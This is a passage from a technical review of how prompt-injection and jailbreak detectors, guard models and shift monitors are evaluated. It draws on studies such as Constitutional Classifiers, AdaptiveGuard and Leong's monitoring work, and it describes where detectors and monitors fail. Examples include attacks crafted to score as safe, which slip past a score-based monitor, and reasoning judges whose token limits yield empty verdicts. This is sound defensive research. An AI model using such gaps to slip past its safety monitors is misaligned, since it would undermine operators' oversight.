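This works best for slices that are likely to behave alike, such as one attack in several related languages. If a detector's true recall in one unusual slice is zero, the same formula with 30 attacks would estimate it at 49%, so evaluators should also publish the raw counts. The formula changes estimates little when slices differ as much as MTK's twelve attack families do. On Llama-3, recall had a standard deviation of 28 points between families, and the formula moves the estimate for the smallest family, with 19 prompts, by less than one point.

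### Four test sets, four rankings

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, from May 2026, shows how much the choice of test data can matter. The researchers trained detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and the deepset injection collection. They chose each threshold on 149 further prompts from this pool, then kept it for four tests:

- The in-domain test has 109 attacks and 40 harmless prompts from the same pool.
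- The harmful-request test pairs 384 HarmBench prompts with 384 ordinary instructions.
- The hard-negative test pairs 339 injections with 339 harmless prompts that contain typical attack words.
- The standard injection test is the Qualifire collection, with 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts.

The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts, over three random splits of the training pool. The word-count model weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are. The embedding model classifies vectors from a pretrained encoder, and the last two models are fine-tuned text classifiers.

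| Detector | In-domain | Harmful requests | Hard negatives | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.595 | 0.496 | 0.808 | 0.673 |
| Embeddings | 0.830 | 0.717 | 0.615 | 0.715 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.748 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| DeBERTa | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.731 | 0.637 |

Of the four models, the word-count model performs worst in-domain and best on the hard negatives. The researchers think the injections in that test have a distinctive vocabulary. The result doesn't isolate the effect of hard negatives, because the attacks also come from a different source than those in the other tests.

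Adding simple flags for certain phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier rules, raised the word-count model's in-domain score to 0.642 but lowered its hard-negative score to 0.621. A developer who tested only on in-domain data would have kept the flags.

On the standard injections, RoBERTa ranked prompts better than the embedding model, with an AUROC of 0.840 against 0.803, but its macro-F1 was lower, evidently because the threshold from the training pool suited it badly there. The study also reports recall at fixed false positive rates, but those figures can't reveal this problem because they are calculated from each test set's own results, which amounts to resetting the threshold every time.

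They do show that detectors' rankings change even with a new threshold for each test. LLM Guard, which the researchers did not retrain, caught 27.4% of in-domain attacks at a 5% false positive rate, far fewer than any of the four detectors above. It caught 0.3% in the hard-negative test and 33.3% of the standard injections, the latter more than any detector the researchers had trained.

Some of these figures are imprecise. The in-domain test has only 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm is a false positive rate of 2.5%, and the test can't measure a rate of 1%. In the hard-negative test, DeBERTa's recall averaged 60% at a false positive rate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 37 points across the three divisions. The study also reports trouble with short prompts and with harmless prompts full of attack words, but the researchers defined these slices after seeing the results. Another evaluator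 should check these findings on new data before relying on them.

### Averages and the worst slice

Readers will usually want a single number to compare detectors. Suppose two detectors have the same false positive rate and the following recall:

| | Share of attacks | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play in English | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Role-play in Arabic | 9% | 60% | 80% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 1% | 20% | 75% |
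| **Plain average** | | 58% | 80% |
| **Traffic-weighted average** | | 91% | 84% |
| **Worst slice** | | 20% | 75% |

The traffic-weighted average is the overall recall defined earlier, so it holds only while the mix of attacks stays the same. A scores best on it, even though A misses four fifths of the hidden instructions, which may do the most damage.

A plain average doesn't need traffic data, but it depends on how the evaluator divides the attacks. Splitting English role-play into five slices with the same recall would raise A's plain average from 58% to 79%.

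The detector's score on its worst slice matters most if attackers can find that slice and switch to it. This score gives no information about the other slices, and it tends to be lower by chance when a test has many small slices. Evaluators who publish it should say how many attacks it is based on and whether they repeated the test.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses the unweighted average of F1 across three text datasets as its headline score. The datasets are WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450), which was built to provoke false alarms. Equal weights stop ToxicChat from dominating, but they also make one XSTest prompt count about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. *CorrectGuard* (2026) also weights datasets equally in its leave-one-dataset-out results.

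The headline F1 score also depends on the share of unsafe prompts, which is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest.

Artificial Analysis also publishes each guard's recall and the share of safe prompts it allows on each dataset, and advises operators to choose a guard based on which type of error is worse for them. Those charts are more useful than the headline result to someone choosing for a particular product. NVIDIA was a partner in the comparison, which includes NVIDIA's own guards, though Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently.

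### Reporting what nobody tested

A coverage report also has to list the slices that have no result. In a table comparing earlier detectors, Zhang and colleagues write "No" for tests that the original papers did not report, and explain that this doesn't mean the detector would fail them. "Not reported" would have been clearer, because readers often see a table without its caption.

Here is how a library might report on the detector for its chat assistant. The figures are invented, and all slices use the same threshold. Each slice includes harmless inputs in the same form as the attacks, because a detector may flag everything in an unfamiliar language or template.

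| Slice | Could be in the training data? | Attacks flagged (95% interval) | Matching harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English role-play, known templates | Yes | 388 of 400, 97% (95–98%) | 6 of 400, 1.5% |
| English role-play, new templates | No | 150 of 200, 75% (69–80%) | 30 of 200, 15% |
| Portuguese role-play | Unknown | 27 of 30, 90% (74–97%) | 12 of 300, 4% |
| Portuguese ciphers | Unknown | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
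| Instructions in scanned letters | No | Undefined: the detector receives no images | Undefined |

The unweighted average of the three measured recalls is 87%. But the detector stops none of the attacks in scanned letters, and its recall on Portuguese ciphers could be anything from 0% to 100%. The average share of attacks it stops across all five slices is therefore between 52% and 72%. Reporting only the 87% would overstate the detector's performance by leaving out two slices.

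## What widens coverage, and what does each remedy leave uncovered?

The library in the last example could raise a low entry by retraining its detector on more kinds of attack or by adding a second detector. Neither would help with the scanned letters unless a detector receives images. The library could also keep updating its detector after release, or monitor incoming messages for changes.

### More varied training data

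Most of the seven remedies that failed to close the gap in Fomin's experiments only changed how the probe used its existing prompts. Another option is to generate new ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the AI company Anthropic does this. They start from a constitution, a list of rules in plain language that describes permitted and forbidden content, and then take these steps:

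1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on the list, harmless as well as harmful.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, alone or in combination.
3. A language model writes further attacks from descriptions of jailbreak techniques.
4. The researchers fine-tune one model to classify prompts and another to classify answers. They add ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

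The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so the software can stop a harmful answer partway.

The main test made 5,681 attempts to get information about chemical weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using techniques that step 2 had left out. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With them, at most 5% did, so the classifiers stopped about 94% or more of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

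However, all the attempts were variations on the same ten questions, so the test covers many jailbreaks but few requests. The researchers also chose the thresholds that worked best on their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the 95% figure is slightly too high.

In a related experiment, the output classifiers caught a larger share of the held-out attacks than of the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations other than unusually good generalisation. The new techniques changed the prompts, whereas the output classifier scores the answers, which may have resembled those in its training data. The held-out jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers worse, and the researchers suspect that such answers look more suspicious. The "out-of-distribution" set was therefore not clearly new to the output classifiers.

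Checking answers could widen a detector's coverage, because a dangerous answer may look much the same whichever jailbreak produced it, leaving the detector fewer forms to learn. An encoded answer would be an exception, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to elicit one.

These classifiers cover only the harms in their rules. The rules for chemical weapons list phishing scams and fake IDs as content to allow, so recall on such requests should be close to zero. Covering another harm requires new rules and more training, so somebody must first have thought of that harm. False alarms were more common on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

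Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for most companies to use it. A later version refused about 1.7% and let through fewer of the recorded attacks, though those attacks had not been designed to defeat it.

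### General language models as detectors

An operator could use a general language model as the detector instead of training one. Such a model is trained on a huge range of text, including languages and subjects missing from attack datasets. In the BELLS tests, GPT-4 with a one-line instruction did better than products built for the task. Meta's AlignmentCheck, which also uses a general model, ranked hijacked sessions well on a benchmark where the detectors trained on other data performed at chance.

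Training a classifier can still work better than prompting a larger model when the developer knows which harm to look for. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers, built on the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a judge. They gave Sonnet a plain instruction, an instruction to reason first, or a prompt with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than Sonnet did with any of these prompts, and added fewer refusals. But the same team wrote the rules, generated the training data and built the test, so the comparison provides little evidence about harms that nobody anticipated.

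The trained classifiers were also cheaper than a judge built on the model that writes the answers. In a sample of Anthropic's traffic, the average exchange had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, answering costs as much as 19,323 + 5 × 607 = 22,358 input tokens. The judge has to process the prompt and the answer again, which adds 19,930 input tokens, or 89%, to the cost. Reasoning before each verdict would add another 11%. The trained classifiers added 23.7%, mainly because they use a cheaper model.

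The false positive rate depends on the model and its instructions. Leong (2026) found in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of 49 attacks designed to fool another detector and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. If 1% of inputs were attacks of this kind, its precision would be about 55%. That is good for such a cheap judge, but the false positive rate may be very different with another instruction, as Fomin's four wordings showed.

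Reasoning models used as judges can fail without accuracy tests necessarily revealing it. Operators sometimes limit a judge's output tokens, and if the hidden reasoning uses them all, the judge returns an empty reply. The software calling the judge may then convert that reply into a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts.

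Leong estimates that o3 needs a limit of 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the harmless prompts, and 117 tokens for half of the attacks. With a limit of 80, it would therefore score most of the harmless prompts but fewer than half of the attacks. The attacks were longer and contained added strings, so their harmfulness may not explain the difference. An operator should treat an empty reply as an error and test the limit on attacks as well as on harmless prompts.

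General models therefore seem a good choice for attacks that nobody has collected yet, as long as the operator tests the exact model, instruction and token limit. For a well-defined harm with plenty of traffic, a trained classifier is probably cheaper and better.

### A guard that argues both sides

Developers can also train a guard model to reason before it gives a verdict. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) did this in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* with ARBITER, which they built from Llama-3.1-8B. ARBITER writes a short argument that the prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It then gives a verdict and, for an unsafe prompt, the phrases that support that verdict.

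Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over every token, so a one-word verdict affects the average much less than dozens of words of reasoning. The researchers averaged the error separately for each part of the output and gave the verdict ten times the weight of the reasoning.

They trained three versions of ARBITER, each on one dataset, and tested every version on all three. In five of the six tests on an unfamiliar dataset, ARBITER had a higher F1 than the other guards trained on the same data. The table gives its recall, followed by its false positive rate:

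| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 86% / 13% | 84% / 12% | 78% / 3% |
| WildGuardMix | 92% / 38% | 86% / 6% | 88% / 5% |
| ToxicChat | 74% / 13% | 64% / 7% | 90% / 2% |

The version trained on AEGIS2.0 does almost as well on WildGuardMix as on its own data. The one trained on WildGuardMix catches more attacks on AEGIS2.0 than on its own data, but it flags 38% of the safe prompts there, six times its usual rate. This isn't apparent from its F1 of 81.9. The datasets may define harm differently, but an operator who shared AEGIS2.0's definition would still get the false alarms. The version trained on ToxicChat instead misses 36% of the unsafe prompts in WildGuardMix.

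Arguing both sides helped only with the new way of averaging errors. With ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered F1 in five of the six transfers compared with a model that didn't reason. With the new averaging, ARBITER beat that model in every transfer except WildGuardMix to ToxicChat, where its F1 was 68.8 against 71.9. Islam and colleagues did not report a model that used the new averaging without reasoning, so the averaging may account for part of the gain. But under the new averaging, arguing both sides beat ordinary reasoning in all six transfers, by 0.1 to 4.2 points.

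ARBITER also caught 96% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, another jailbreak dataset, and flagged 8% of its harmless prompts. The researchers call this an out-of-domain test, but this version of ARBITER was trained on data from WildGuard, and six of the eight people behind WildGuard also worked on WildJailbreak. The two datasets may therefore have more in common than most pairs.

The reasoning made ARBITER about ten times slower than a guard that gives its verdict directly, at 0.66 seconds per prompt instead of 0.07.

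### Combining detectors

Suppose an operator runs two detectors and blocks an input if either flags it. Together they catch everything the better detector catches. They can't catch more than the sum of their separate shares, and they reach that sum only if they never catch the same attack. If their recalls on one kind of attack are r_1 and r_2, then

larger of r_1 and r_2 ≤ joint recall ≤ smaller of r_1 + r_2 and 100%

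The same limits apply to false positives. For Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, Fomin's separate results give these ranges:

| Kind of input | Flagged by at least one detector |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4–100% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5–77.4% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3–64.7% |
| Extraction attacks | 100% |
| Mixed sets | 54.5–93.3% |
| Attacks through agent tools | undefined |
| Harmless prompts | 3.0–3.4% |

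The pair covers harmful requests and extraction attacks well because each detector fills the other's largest gap. But neither could process the tool schemas, so the pair's coverage of them still can't be measured.

To find out where in a range the joint recall lies, an evaluator has to run both detectors on the same attacks. If c is the second detector's recall on the attacks that the first one misses, then

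joint recall = r_1 + (1 − r_1)·c

If the two detectors' errors were independent, together they would catch 63% of the jailbreaks. But errors are often related, because developers train on the same public datasets. In one measurement of c, from Leong, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of the 49 attacks (76%) that a DeBERTa classifier scored as safe. Those attacks were aimed only at DeBERTa, so c could be much lower for attacks that are hard for detectors in general.

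Classifiers can make less similar errors if they read different material, such as the model's input and its output. In a sample of prompts from Anthropic's paid attackers, 14% succeeded against the model without classifiers, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past the input classifier.

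Adding a second detector can lower recall if the operator cannot allow more false alarms. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, one detector caught 75% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 1% with two such detectors, the operator has to limit each to 0.5%, which reduces each detector's recall to 66%. The pair then catches 66% of attacks if both detectors miss the same ones, and 89% if their errors are independent.

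Blocking an input only when both detectors flag it can reduce false positives, but it can also miss attacks that one detector would catch alone. For Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, the false positive rate would be at most 0.4%, but recall on jailbreaks would be at most 28.9% and could be zero.

### Learning after release

New attacks will appear after any detector's training ends. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a detector in *AdaptiveGuard* that looks for unfamiliar prompts and trains on them. The detector is based on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant uses a language model.

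It represents each prompt as a vector f and measures the distance to the average safe and the average unsafe prompt in its training data. For an average μ, the distance is

d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Here Σ describes how the training vectors vary, so a difference counts for less in a direction where ordinary prompts already vary a lot. AdaptiveGuard treats a prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller of its two distances exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts. An unfamiliar prompt triggers an update that changes only a small set of added weights, to protect what the model has already learned.

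AdaptiveGuard correctly flagged as unfamiliar 95.5% of 1,050 test prompts from ten kinds of jailbreak. Its precision of 96.8% implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%.

The jailbreaks were not entirely new to AdaptiveGuard, because Yang and colleagues had used 17,176 examples from another jailbreak collection to teach it to recognise unfamiliar prompts. They had also removed prompts of 100 characters or more from its ordinary training data, to match what Transurban's customers write. Many jailbreak templates are far longer, so AdaptiveGuard may flag some of them as unfamiliar because of their length alone. It could flag a long invoice pasted in by a customer for the same reason.

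AdaptiveGuard needed a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38) to reach its best detection rate on a new kind of jailbreak. Llama Guard needed a median of 4 with the same method. F1 on the ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, varying by no more than 0.4 points. Updating all of the model's weights instead reduced F1 to 80%.

When a single model learned all ten kinds of attack in turn, it caught every test attack of each kind. But the paper describes testing each kind right after the model had trained on it, so the result doesn't show whether the model still recognised the first kind after learning the tenth.

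The reported tests also include no harmless prompts in the new formats. After two updates, the model may treat everything in a template as unsafe, even a request for a recipe. Labelling was easy in the experiment because every prompt used for updates was an attack. In real use, if 1% of prompts were new attacks and AdaptiveGuard also marked 3.5% of the others as unfamiliar, 78% of its updates would come from prompts that were not new attacks. Someone would have to label these correctly, or the detector could learn to block ordinary customers.

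### Noticing that the inputs have changed

A shift monitor looks for changes across many inputs. Leong tested one that uses only the scores a detector already produces. It stores an early set of scores as a reference and compares it with the most recent ones, usually 100 of each. For every possible score x, it calculates the share of scores at or below x in both sets. The largest difference between these shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

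D = max over x of | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |

The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set on harmless traffic.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, most of them harmful. In all 800 runs, the monitor eventually raised an alarm. In 106 of them, it either did so before the change or also raised one on a separate harmless stream, which leaves 86.8% valid detections. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 40 prompts. The table shows how the delay varied, averaged over windows of 100 and 200:

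| Detector | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts in Singlish | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

Some of the paraphrased and Singlish prompts were actually refusals by the model asked to rewrite them, so those delays are approximate. Still, a delay measured for one detector or one type of change doesn't apply to the others.

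These delays are short because every prompt after the change is of the new kind. In a simulation where new prompts made up a constant share of traffic, the monitor needed that share to be 20% to detect the change at least 80% of the time, and detection took an average of 365 prompts. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but it took about 930 prompts. Leong did not test shares below 4%, and attacks are often rarer than that.

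Harmless changes in traffic can also cause false alarms. DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when it received harmless prompts from five different sources. Setting the threshold on equally varied traffic should reduce the rate, but the operator needs to know what normal traffic looks like.

Even a correct alarm doesn't show whether recall has fallen. The scores of all inputs depend on the attacks, the harmless inputs and the proportion of each. The share of inputs a detector flags, for example, is

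flagged share = p·r + (1 − p)·f

where p is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Suppose an operator normally flags 1.9% of inputs and the share rises to 2.8%. Very different changes could explain this:

| What changed | Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 90% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| More attacks | 2% | 90% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
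| More false alarms | 1% | 90% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Many attacks of a new kind | 5% | 37% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Twice the attacks, half the recall | 2% | 45% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

In the last row, the detector misses 11 times as many attacks as before, but the flagged share stays the same. The full distribution of scores contains more information than the flagged share, but it also can't reveal missed attacks if they score like harmless inputs. Leong found such a case with 22 attacks designed to make DeBERTa give a safe score. In 38 of 40 runs, the monitor on DeBERTa's scores did not detect them.

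A monitor that uses the protected model's activations might notice attacks like these. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares a batch of prompts with an attack-free reference set and tests whether their activations come from the same distribution. The test also identifies the features that differ most. On a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features separated the jailbreaks into direct requests and requests inside a longer framework. This could help an operator decide which new slices to examine. But harmless prompts from a new group of customers can also differ from the reference set, so the alarm doesn't measure recall either.

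Leong also tested whether a detector could adapt after an alarm without new labels. The method, conformal prediction, returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single verdict. If the set contains both labels or neither, the detector abstains, and the operator could send the case to a person. Labelled examples determine how large the sets must be to contain the correct label 90% of the time. (Statisticians call this share "coverage", but it is unrelated to a detector's coverage vector.)

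When the inputs change, the 90% rate no longer holds. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the sets based on Llama Guard's scores contained the correct label only 17.5% of the time. After an alarm, the method therefore trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and gives more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new inputs.

For three of the four detectors, this classifier separated old examples from new ones so well that no old example appeared similar to the new ones. The old examples therefore all received the same minimum weight, and Llama Guard's share rose by only 1.5 points. Reducing each vector to 32 numbers helped on the public jailbreaks, where Llama Guard's share rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong did not test this fix on the other changes or measure how often the detectors abstained. The abstention rate matters because a detector that always returned both labels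 would be right 100% of the time without deciding anything.

To find out whether recall has fallen, someone has to label some of the new inputs, including those the detector passed. This takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. At a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 90%, only about one in every 1,000 passed inputs is a missed attack, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three. An alarm can show which batches to sample first, but a batch that raised no alarm may also contain missed attacks.
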